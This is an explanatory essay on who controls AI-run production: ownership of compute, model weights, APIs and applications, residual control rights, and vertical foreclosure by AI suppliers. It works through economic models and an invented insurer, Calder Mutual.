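# Who controls AI-run production: ownership of AI systems, terms of use and economic power

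## What it means to own an AI system that does the producing

In AI-run production, AI systems make goods or deliver services by doing work that employees used to do, such as writing software, answering customers or deciding insurance claims. The firm that sells the result often rents the system over the internet from the company that built it, and that company may rent its computers from another. Several companies can therefore own parts of the system that decides a single claim, and each has some say over whether the work gets done, how, and at what price. How much say a company has depends on which part it owns.

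### The layers

The lowest layer is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML furthest upstream, where they supply everyone after them. Next come cloud companies, which own data centres and rent them out.

Most AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models), do not own the vast majority of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of public estimates. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind, another frontier developer, presumably runs mostly on Google's machines.

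Besides compute, an AI system needs model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the trained model. Running the model to get work out of it is called inference. Weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. The developer usually owns the weights. It can keep them on servers it controls, which makes the model closed, or let anyone download and run them under a licence, which makes it an open-weight model.

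Customers reach a closed model through an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer usually runs the API, though the big cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside open-weight ones. The last layer is the finished application that a policyholder or claims handler deals with. It may belong to the producing firm or to a software vendor that owns none of the layers beneath it. Many newer applications consist of AI agents, programs in which a model works through a series of steps and operates other software.

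The stack is a simplification. Cen and colleagues prefer to call it a network, because one company often fills several roles. Google, for example, owns data centres, trains models, rents compute to Anthropic and uses AI in its own search engine.

### Owning, renting and holding a licence

A renter pays to use something for a limited time. A licence holder may use something that still belongs to the licensor, on the licensor's conditions. Consumers often mix these up. *What Does Ownership Mean in the Digital Age?* (2016), a book review published by Copyright and Technology, notes that clicking "buy" in an online film or music shop usually gets the customer only a licence, on terms the retailer sets.

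The owner's rights beyond that are harder to define, and the most useful definition comes from economics. No contract covers everything that can happen. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) argues that owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. He calls this the residual control right.

His example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract that sets the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner decides what to dig and can demand a high price for the cleaner coal, because hauling coal from another mine would cost the plant even more. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant's owner had bought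 the mine in advance, he could have ordered low-ash coal. An owner who foresees this danger may instead build the plant between several mines and pay the transport costs.

A contract for an AI model has similar gaps. It may set a price per request and a level of uptime but leave the model's owner to decide how the next version will treat a disputed medical bill.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly still holds the copyright, if there is one, and can write restrictions into the licence. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that such restrictions are hard to enforce and that nobody can recall copies already downloaded. In practice, anyone who has a copy can make most day-to-day decisions about it as if they owned it.

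A company can also control things it doesn't own. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a critical study from the British think tank Common Wealth, compares the large cloud companies to franchisors, which own the brand and the methods and dictate terms to restaurants or hotels that belong to other people. This still fits Hart's account, because the franchisor owns the brand and methods that the restaurant cannot do without.

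### Four powers

An owner who holds the right to decide can use it on customers in four main ways.

The owner of an AI system can raise its price only as far as the customer's switching cost allows. This is everything the customer would lose in money, time and quality by moving to another supplier. A firm that has built its procedures around one model would find it hard to switch, like a power plant built beside a single mine.

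**Refusing or withdrawing service.** An owner can turn a customer away, cut one off, or retire a model the customer relies on. A milder form is tiered access, where the public gets a weaker or more restricted model while selected partners, or the owner alone, use a stronger one. Vertical foreclosure occurs when a supplier withholds or degrades an input to weaken customers who compete with its own products.

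The owner of an AI system can set contract conditions for its customers through terms of use, including usage policies that ban certain purposes. Owners commonly restrict distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, because a customer could use it to build a substitute.

**Observing use.** As customers work, they create usage data such as prompts, files, outputs and activity records. Whoever runs the model can see this data, even if the contract limits what they may do with it.

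*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, borrows two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. States that control the hubs of global networks can deny adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). Private owners of AI systems have similar powers on a smaller scale, because they can refuse access to their systems and observe how people use them.

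Akimitsu also gives a reason to worry more about being refused an input than about its price, at least for inputs far upstream. If an input makes up 3 percent of a firm's costs, doubling its price raises those costs by 3 percent, but losing the input can stop production altogether. This reasoning weakens as the input's share of costs grows, so a firm that has replaced most of its payroll with spending on AI models has to worry about both refusal and price.

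### An insurer with four ways to run its claims

Calder Mutual, an invented home insurer, once employed 400 claims handlers. AI agents now deal with about 2,000 claims a day, and 40 people remain for the hardest cases.

Allianz already uses AI agents for similar work in Australia. Since July 2025, the insurer has used a system called Project Nemo for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the steps. A planner agent starts the process, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check that the policy covers the loss, that there was a storm, and that nothing suggests fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum, and an audit agent writes a summary for an employee, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says all this takes under five minutes. Calder goes further and lets its agents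 approve most payments themselves.

Calder could set this up in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who can change the work | Who can stop it | Who can watch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machines, open-weight model | Calder | Calder | Calder |
| Rented machines, open-weight model | Calder | Calder; the cloud company, until Calder moves elsewhere | Calder; the cloud company in part, depending on the set-up |
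| Closed model through an API | The developer changes the model; Calder changes its instructions and procedures | Calder; the developer; the developer's cloud company | Calder; the developer, within the contract |
| Finished claims service | The vendor, and the developer behind it; Calder adjusts settings | Calder; the vendor; the developer; the cloud company | The vendor; possibly the developer; Calder sees what the vendor shows it |

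With its own machines and an open-weight model, Calder can retrain the model on old claims, keep it unchanged for ten years or switch it off, and the developer sees none of the claims. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) reports similar reasons for running models locally among hobbyists and small firms on an online forum, who describe commercial APIs as opaque, unstable and invasive of privacy. However, the largest open models need compute on the scale of a data centre. Calder also still depends on the developer to release better models, which the table does not show.

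Renting the machines solves the hardware problem but makes the firm dependent on a cloud company. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) states that nearly all AI deployments depend on the big clouds, so most firms are already in this position. The cloud company can close Calder's account, but Calder can keep a copy of the weights and start again on another cloud, roughly as a power plant built between several mines can switch suppliers. Allianz offers a partial parallel. In early 2025, it was running a sealed-off copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek for its staff, alongside closed models from OpenAI, in a cloud environment that Microsoft provided. By November 2026, it was describing the same staff tool as built on AWS Quick, an Amazon product.

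Calder gives up the most control under the third arrangement, because it no longer has the model file. In January 2026 Allianz and Anthropic announced that they were developing custom agents for motor and health claims, along with systems that log every decision, its rationale and the data behind it. Logs like these let an insurer check the work, but the insurer still can't keep a model that the developer has decided to retire. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so Calder would have about two months to test a replacement on its own claims. Kapoor and colleagues stress that developers of closed models also decide alone what counts as acceptable behaviour. If a new version refused to read photographs of injuries, Calder could complain to the developer but could not overrule it.

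Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on their own examples. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the customer brings data and expertise, while the provider supplies the base model and the computers and delivers the customised version as a service. Calder's knowledge of claims would therefore end up inside a model it could not take to another provider.

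Buying the finished service takes the least work but leaves Calder with the least say. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that CLARA Analytics now sells what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. The particular risk of this arrangement is that a company Calder has no contract with could make a decision that disrupts the service. This happened on a small scale to customers of Make, which sells tools for automating office work. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned them that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. They had to pick a replacement because Anthropic had retired the two models.

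In the table, Calder loses much more control by giving up the weights than by giving up the machines, as long as it can rent other machines and the open model is good enough for the job.

### Is this different from electricity or software?

Firms have always depended on inputs they do not own, such as the electricity an insurer needs to settle claims. There are three reasons to think dependence on AI could be different, some stronger than others.

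The owner's power to change the system remotely has the weakest claim to being new. A power company can cut a customer off but cannot change what a kilowatt-hour does, and an old program on an office computer keeps working after its maker stops supporting it. But many products lost that independence long before AI agents arrived. *The Tethered Economy*, by Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, describes "tethered" goods, which stay linked to their seller after the sale. Case Western Reserve University, where Perzanowski taught, gives Google Home and Amazon Alexa as common examples. A closed AI model is also tethered, but it does much more work than those devices.

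The owner can also see the content of the work. Calder's electricity supplier learns only how much power Calder used, but a model handling claims has to read the medical report, the photographs and the reasons for suspecting fraud. Online software already gave its owners some of this access. AI widens the range of later uses for the material, and contracts will not have foreseen many of them, which again raises the question of who holds residual control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this question to data and finds that American rules mostly leave unforeseen uses to the firm in control of the data, while European and Indian rules rely on the consent of the person concerned. Common Wealth goes further and argues that rented models improve on the data customers feed them, which reinforces the lead of the companies renting them out, though this holds only where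 the owner trains on customers' data.

The strongest reason is that Calder no longer has enough staff to do the work itself. When older claims software failed, it still had 400 people who knew how to settle a claim. Forty cannot settle 2,000 a day, and after some years there may be few others left to hire. Hart notes that buying the coal mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, since the manager could then demand a huge raise from the new owner. Ordinarily workers have the know-how and a company owns the asset, so each limits the other's power. An AI model that replaces the staff gives its owner both.

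How far this has gone is unclear. Kahl (2026) reports in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* that Allianz Partners, a travel insurance and assistance business with more than 22,000 employees, will cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs, citing AI as a reason. ERGO, part of Munich Re, aims to cut about 1,000 in Germany, partly for the same reason. These cuts are sizeable, but more than nine in ten jobs at Allianz Partners will remain, and nothing in the announcements suggests that either firm has lost the knowledge needed to handle claims. Meanwhile, the American insurer State Farm is adding 3,000 claims jobs, according to a headline in Claims Journal. Calder is an extreme case that helps show where the dependence would lead.

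### The kinds of evidence

Economists can use theory to work out what owners would gain from using their powers and when customers would be wise to stay independent, though the answers depend on the assumptions. Market data show market shares, prices and how often customers switch, but a large share of a market does not by itself prove power over it. Owners' contracts show what they have reserved the right to do, but whether a court would uphold those terms depends on the law.

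Reported cases show owners using these rights, but they over-represent disputes that reached the press. Usage logs and audits provide evidence of what owners learn about customers and what customers can verify about the model. Much of this evidence comes from the owners. Regulators can demand documents that other outsiders can't see, but they work slowly. The only evidence about the long run, when AI systems might do most of the producing, is argument and expert judgement, and the experts disagree.

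## Theory: does AI move decisions to the centre?

Calder Mutual's 400 claims handlers knew things that its head office did not, such as which local roofers padded their invoices. Economists have long treated this kind of knowledge as a reason to leave decisions with the people who have it. AI may weaken that reason by collecting the knowledge in one system, which would make it very important who owns that system.

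### Hayek's knowledge problem

In the 1930s and early 1940s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have enough. Experts can gather scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who earns a living by using spare space on half-empty tramp steamers and an estate agent who deals in temporary opportunities.

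Hayek argued that statistics cannot carry such knowledge to a centre, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters. Conditions also change from day to day, so he thought the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot". That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and learns it from prices. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why.

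Hayek argued against central planning of an entire economy, but the same reasoning applies inside a large firm. He did not favour monopoly either, describing it as a halfway house between planning and competition that few people like once they see it.

### Why ownership affects effort

Hayek explains who should decide, but not who should own the machines and buildings. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, answer that question with the idea behind Hart's coal mine. If a publisher wants a second print run that its contract with a printer does not mention, the owner of the press can demand a larger share of the profit before agreeing to it. A publisher who expects this has less reason to invest in the relationship.

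The publisher could buy the press, but then the printer would lose bargaining power and have less reason to invest. So as a rule, ownership should go to the party whose effort matters most.

Grossman and Hart check this against the American insurance industry of the 1980s. Some agents owned their client lists and could move the clients to another insurer, while others worked from lists the company owned. On their theory, agents should own the lists where clients might not renew, because the agents' effort matters most there. Consistent with this, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12 percent in life insurance, where clients switch less. This is a correlation in one industry, but it shows that the theory can apply to an asset made of information.

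In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) define ownership of an asset as only the right to keep other people from using it. They imagine a chef on a luxury yacht who could learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100. A tycoon, the only possible customer, would value the result at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon after learning the cuisine. An equal split would give him 80, less than his cost, so he doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef bargains with the tycoon alone. He gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

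The theory assumes that know-how stays in people's heads. Moore's (1991) thesis in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* is that nobody can buy or sell human capital, so people influence one another by controlling physical things. That assumption fails if AI can copy the chef's skill.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, assume that AI will eventually be able to do all the cognitive work people do, and ask who should own what. One of their examples is a café chain, which in the basic model has two local managers and a headquarters. Each of the three decides how much effort to put in, for instance into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort. They bargain over the proceeds afterwards.

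The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a bargaining rule that Hart and Moore also use. Each party receives what it would add, on average, to the group already there if the three arrived in random order. A manager arrives last in one third of the possible orders and finds only headquarters in one sixth. In the remaining half, he arrives before headquarters and adds only what he could earn alone, because the model does not let the two managers do business without headquarters.

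Now let v be what a little extra effort by a manager yields when he works with headquarters and one café. Two numbers describe the business:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is at least 1. The manager's extra effort yields λv if headquarters can run both cafés together.
- The local autonomy share, α, lies between 0 and 1. The same effort yields αv if the manager takes his café and works alone.

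| Who is cooperating | Weight | Yield if headquarters owns both cafés | Yield if each manager owns his café |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | Same | Same |
| The manager and headquarters | 1/6 | λv | v |
| The manager alone | 1/2 | 0 | αv |

The multiplier appears in the middle row because ownership determines how many cafés are left to run when the other manager leaves. Headquarters still has two if it owns both, but if the managers own them, the one who leaves takes his café with him.

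The top row is the same under both arrangements, so it cancels. Central ownership therefore gives a manager the stronger incentive if λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés. Everyone in the model tends to do too little, because each keeps only part of the value they add. So when λ > 1 + 3α, central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives and produces more value in total, which is the paper's Proposition 1.

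Suppose v is 600 dollars and α is 0.2. Leaving aside the top row, a manager who owns his café gets 100 dollars from the middle row and 60 from the bottom row, or 160 in total. A manager whose café belongs to headquarters gets 100 dollars times λ. Central ownership therefore gives a manager more reason to work only if the multiplier λ exceeds 1.6.

That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a business that fails it may still do better under central ownership. With λ at 1.4, for example, the managers would put in less effort under central ownership, but headquarters would put in more, and this could outweigh the managers' reduced effort if headquarters' effort mattered enough.

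Proposition 2 brings in Hayek by supposing that each café depends on knowledge its manager cannot hand over. If one manager leaves, his café is worthless even if headquarters owns both buildings, so the multiplier disappears from the middle row. Taking the cafés away from the managers now removes their fallback of αv and gives headquarters nothing. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large the gains from coordination.

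AI makes the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI systems digitise old records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person has noticed. Walmart's head office can now learn from checkout data much of what a local shopkeeper once knew about his customers. Once a café can run without its particular manager, the test of λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

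However, making knowledge transferable only removes an obstacle to centralisation. In workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler model with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. In that model, transferable knowledge could justify ownership by either, depending on whose effort was worth more. The published model tends to favour the centre because of the coordination multiplier, but the paper does not estimate the multiplier's size for any industry.

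### When headquarters can't follow everything

Even if all the knowledge could travel, somebody would have to make use of it. Proposition 3 covers a firm with N units whose headquarters can process information from only K of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership yields more whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.24. A headquarters that can follow five cafés needs a multiplier of about 2.49, because it gets the coordination gain on only half of them. One that can follow all ten needs about 1.24. AI raises K by reading more at once, looking facts up in large databases and working faster. As before, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

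This result calls for caution because the formula counts the coordination gain only under central ownership. Ten independent owners who coordinate through a shared booking or purchasing system get none of it. If they could get some, the multiplier would have to be higher to justify centralising.

The other problem predates AI. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmström (1999) objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Hart and Holmstrom, in *A Theory of Firm Scope*, acknowledge a general view that the approach suits owner-managed firms better than large companies. The manager of a chain café, for example, rarely owns the ovens and is unlikely to own them in future. Calder's claims handlers never owned anything they worked with either. Calder could still move their decisions to head office, but the model is less useful for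 judging whether it should.

### Cookies, Walmart and market shares

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with their predictions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had taken decision-making away from the stores. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

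They also cite figures on rising market concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than headcount.

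The Mrs. Fields case is good evidence that software can take decisions away from shop managers. The market shares are weaker evidence because they measure sales, not who makes the decisions. A chain can double its sales and still let its store managers choose the stock. Chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper purchasing.

More importantly, nearly all of this evidence predates powerful AI. The Mrs. Fields system followed rules that people had written down, and Walmart's network mostly moved numbers that could always have been put in a table. Neither had to capture the tacit knowledge that Hayek thought could never be passed to a central authority. The paper's closest example is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small online shop, made some very bad choices and failed to turn a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict what more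 powerful systems will do.

### What could keep decisions dispersed

The paper discusses several forces that work against centralising decisions. Some knowledge may be hard to write down, such as the feel for a rare medical case. Distance can also delay instructions. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide for itself. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge even where no law requires one.

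Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these forces will weaken or affect only part of the economy. They reply that the argument from tacit knowledge conflicts with the premise of very capable AI, which is a fair but limited answer. They also cite studies from 2025 in which one AI agent did better than a group. This is less convincing, because the number of agents doing the work is a poor guide to who controls it. One company can own a thousand agents, and a shopkeeper can run a single agent on their own computer.

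In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre. In a franchise, the manual often already covers the local routines, while the hard-won skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI makes that skill available to everyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. He also expects AI to spread widely, because 40 percent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024.

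Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move in this direction, but argue that centralisation still prevails where coordination matters a lot. So the dispute is largely about the size of λ and whether independent firms can coordinate without a common owner. Goldfarb cites online marketplaces as evidence that they can. Shopify and Amazon give millions of small sellers logistics, payments and analytics, while the sellers still make the business decisions.

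This is a good answer to the claim that AI will turn shopkeepers into employees, but a weaker one to worries about dependence, because all those sellers rely on the same platform. Goldfarb recognises this and writes that competition among several models, helped by open ones, would limit what AI developers can do with their position. His optimism about small firms therefore depends on their being able to switch suppliers.

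In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), Farach, who works at Microsoft, examines how AI changes the number of people a middle manager can supervise. The paper assumes that each subordinate takes up part of a manager's time and that AI removes the routine part. The manager must still make consequential decisions that are hard to test in advance, so each subordinate requires a minimum amount of time. In one illustration, each subordinate at first takes 30 percent of a manager's time, which limits the team to about three people. If the minimum is 6 percent, AI can raise the limit to about 17. With no minimum, team size has no limit, and a firm of any size would eventually need hardly any managers.

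Farach describes four paths, depending on whether AI helps the best managers most and whether it creates new tasks. They range from "Rising Tide", with broad gains and more work, to "Winner Takes All", in which top managers run ever larger teams. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and its September revision treats the four paths as stages a firm may pass through, because the floors, where they exist, determine how unequal managers' pay will be in the long run. If all managers have the same floor, gaps in their pay eventually close. The floors are assumptions, and Farach stresses that nobody has measured them.

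On centralisation, the evidence Farach reviews may be more useful than the model. Ewens and Giroud studied more than 3,100 American public companies and found that they cut layers of management after adopting AI. But a firm that removes middle managers can pass their decisions up to headquarters or down to staff. An older study by Bloom and colleagues found that information technology moved decisions down while communication technology moved them up, and AI performs both functions.

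### Whose knowledge is it?

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the parties agree at the start who will own each asset. But AI often uses things that nobody clearly owns. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) describes how a new technology can make a neglected resource valuable before the law has settled who may use it. The New York Times sued OpenAI over articles used in training, and Getty Images sued Stability AI over photographs. Beraja and Yuchtman expect similar disputes over genetic data, low-altitude airspace for drones and recordings of athletes' movements.

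The athletes are the closest parallel to Calder's claims handlers. If a system records how an experienced handler questions a suspicious claim and learns to do the same, this would be a transfer of an information asset to headquarters under the model. The handler may never have agreed to the transfer or received anything for it. A handler who expects this will have less reason to build skill, or to show it while the system is recording.

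### When the knowledge sits with a supplier

In the theoretical model, the headquarters is the centre of the firm that makes the product, so Calder's head office would collect what its handlers know, and Calder would own the result. But if Calder fine-tunes a closed AI model, the developer ends up controlling that knowledge. None of these papers includes an analysis of that case, although their methods can be applied to it.

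Suppose Calder could spend 100,000 dollars writing down and testing its handlers' rules of thumb, and a model using them would save it 180,000 dollars. If Calder owns the model, it keeps the whole saving and goes ahead. If a supplier owns the model and can shut Calder out, and the two split the saving equally, as in the yacht example, Calder gets only 90,000 dollars. That is less than the project costs, so Calder drops it.

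Suppose Calder could move to another supplier and still save 36,000, a fifth of the total. It can count on that sum and bargains for half of the other 144,000, so it ends up with 108,000 and the project is profitable again. Suppliers usually post prices rather than haggle over each customer's savings, so the example probably overstates the danger. Still, it suggests that even a limited ability to switch suppliers can protect a customer's incentive to invest.

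If Calder cannot get its knowledge out of the supplier's model at all, the supplier is like the café manager whose knowledge nobody else can use. Read literally, Proposition 2 then implies that the supplier should own the assets used with that knowledge, which here means the insurance business. Licences and capital requirements make this difficult, but the proposition still gives one reason for an AI supplier to compete with its own customers.

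A supplier may also have more to coordinate than any one insurer does. Calder can learn only from its own claims, while a developer that serves fifty insurers could learn from all of their claims, if its contracts allow it. The developer would decide which version of the model Calder can use, what it costs and what it can be used for, but not which claims Calder pays. Calder's head office could therefore gain control over its branches while losing some control over the model it uses to manage them.

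This does not mean that every insurer should own a frontier model because, by Grossman and Hart's reasoning, a developer whose work on the model serves thousands of customers should keep a strong incentive to do it. It might be better for the developer to own the general model and for Calder to keep the claims knowledge in a form that also works with other models, such as written procedures and test cases. Hart and Moore advise putting two assets under one owner when neither is any use without the other, but procedures that work with several models do not depend on any one of them.

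Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* reports that Nadella has been promoting a similar idea, "firm sovereignty", by which he means a company's ability to embed its tacit knowledge in models it controls. According to Heise's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, he considers the location of the data centre the least important factor. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* reports that he later urged firms to build their own tests and training systems, arguing that "you can never offload your learning".

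The advice fits the theory, but it also suits Microsoft, which rents out data centres and benefits if customers switch models without leaving its cloud. Nadella suggests in The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) that firms could use several models or distil their own smaller ones from powerful models. Distilling may be hard to do in practice. Beraja and Yuchtman list model outputs among the contested inputs and name Microsoft and OpenAI as companies trying to stop others from distilling without permission.

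A firm that owns its knowledge may still rent the capacity to use it. Suppose Calder once had ten regional offices, with α at 0.2 and the multiplier λ at 1.5. If AI lets head office follow all ten regions, λ only has to exceed 1.24, so Calder is right to centralise. If the supplier then withdraws the AI and head office can follow only five regions, the threshold rises to 2.49 and centralising is no longer justified. In the theoretical model, the parties choose their arrangement once, at the start, and the cost of reversing it is left out. To reverse it, Calder would have to reopen offices it had closed and find people who still knew the local roofers.

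## Theory: when the supplier also competes with its customers

A developer that rents AI to insurers could also sell insurance. Calder Mutual would then depend on a competitor for the system that handles its claims, and the competitor might gain by serving Calder badly. Economists call this vertical foreclosure, and they were debating when it is profitable long before companies sold AI.

### What an owner can do with a strong model

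The supplier's simplest choice is to sell access to everyone. Training a model is expensive, but running it is much cheaper, and the same model can work in many industries, so every extra customer helps to pay for the training. Competition limits how much the supplier can earn this way. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) noted that leading models were close substitutes and that, according to many observers, prices barely covered the cost of running them. In a market like that, most of the benefit goes to customers.

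The owner can also sell access but give its own products better service. Suppose the developer earns 20 dollars a year in fees on each Calder policy and 100 dollars on each policy its own insurer sells. If slow service costs Calder 1,000 policies, the developer loses 20,000 dollars in fees. It comes out ahead if more than 200 of those policyholders move to its own insurer. It does badly if they go elsewhere, or if Calder notices and moves all its business to another developer.

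Finally, the owner can keep its best model and make the final product itself. It then earns the whole profit on that product, and its competitors have to work with weaker tools. Korinek and Vipra give another reason to keep a model in-house. In what they call an intelligence feedback loop, a lab with a better internal model can build the next one faster, so its lead may grow. This is a reason to withhold the model from other labs, but not necessarily from insurers.

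An AI system's owner that produces alone gives up the fees other firms would have paid to use the system. It also has to know the business it enters, and an AI developer may have little data or expertise in home insurance, for example. Its lead over other developers can also disappear. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, assume that a model's value depends on how it compares with its competitors, so a model that doesn't improve loses value as others do.

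Scarce compute complicates all three choices. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the cost of serving one more request rises steeply as the machines approach full capacity. An owner near full capacity may have to turn customers away to run its own products, even if it doesn't want to harm those customers.

### Why damage a paying customer?

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that an owner usually has no reason to damage a customer it competes with. If Calder can't manage without the model, the developer can raise the price and take most of Calder's profit while Calder does the work. Damaging Calder would reduce the profit the developer could take.

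This works if the owner can charge whatever it likes, but a long contract or a price regulator may prevent that. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, without selling below its own costs, because some of their customers will switch to it. Janusz Ordover and colleagues later found that this can be profitable even when the rivals could do without the input.

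Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, apply this reasoning to AI. They expect owners to disadvantage rivals through slower responses, more errors, tighter usage limits and missing features, while charging everyone the same price. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, and hard to prove because an owner's product can be faster for innocent reasons, such as running on the same machines as the model. They also cite research suggesting that an owner may prefer to keep rivals "living but not thriving". Customers would still have a wide choice of products, but none would seriously threaten the owner's.

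### Besanson's model

A working paper with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), sets out the mathematics. One supplier, U, runs its own application and sells access to N rival applications. U first sets the access fee and the quality of service for itself and for each rival. The rivals then decide whether to enter. U and the rivals that enter choose how much effort to put into their applications and what to charge, and consumers choose an application.

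The quality of an application is

Q = α·q + (1 − α)·e

- q is the quality of the AI service, from 0 to 1, including its speed, reliability and features.
- e is the effort that the application's maker puts in.
- α is the share of quality that comes from the AI service. It is unrelated to the α in the café model.

Consumers follow logit demand, a standard formula in which a better or cheaper product gets a larger share of the market but never all of it. The supplier then gives rivals worse service than it gives itself if

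α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η/q

- m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application.
- s_U is the market share of that application, and s is the share of each rival.
- p is the fee a rival pays for access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market as the supplier's customer.
- η is the percentage by which ρ falls when the rivals' service gets 1 percent worse.
- q is the quality of service that rivals receive.

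The left side is what the supplier gains, at the margin, from improving its own service and worsening its rivals'. The right side is the access revenue it puts at risk. Subtracting the right side from the left and dividing by γ, which measures how quickly quality becomes more expensive to provide, gives the size of the gap:

q_U − q = (1/γ)·{α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] − p·ρ·η/q}

This comes from two separate decisions. The supplier improves its own service until the extra cost equals the extra profit, so γ·q_U = α·m·s_U·(1 − s_U). For rivals, the equivalent condition is γ·q = p·ρ·η/q − α·m·s_U·s, where the last term is the profit the supplier loses when a better rival attracts its customers. The gap is the first result minus the second.

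The paper's verbal explanation mistakenly gives the term for customers won from rivals as α·m·s_U·s_U. The proof in the appendix has α·m·s_U·s, which agrees with the equation. In the example below, the error would make this term three times too large.

### An insurer that rents from its competitor

Suppose Calder's developer opens its own insurer and wins 30 percent of the market, while Calder and the developer's other customers have 10 percent each. Suppose also that α is 0.6 and γ is 0.25. With s_U at 0.3, the logit formula gives a margin of 1/(1 − s_U), or 1.43. The developer's insurer then gets a service quality of 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.25, or 0.72. The quality Calder gets depends on p·ρ·η.

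| Access revenue at risk (p·ρ·η) | Rivals' service quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | About zero |

The example holds market shares fixed, but they would shift as service changed, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Calder is safest when the developer earns a lot from selling access and would lose customers by serving them badly. Calder needs both conditions, because if it pays high fees but cannot leave, η is close to zero and the fees protect it very little.

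Most of the gap in the first row comes from neglect. The developer earns more by improving its own product than by improving its rivals' products, so it would give its rivals only about 0.45 even if it ignored the customers it could win by weakening them. The prospect of winning those customers lowers the figure to 0.40.

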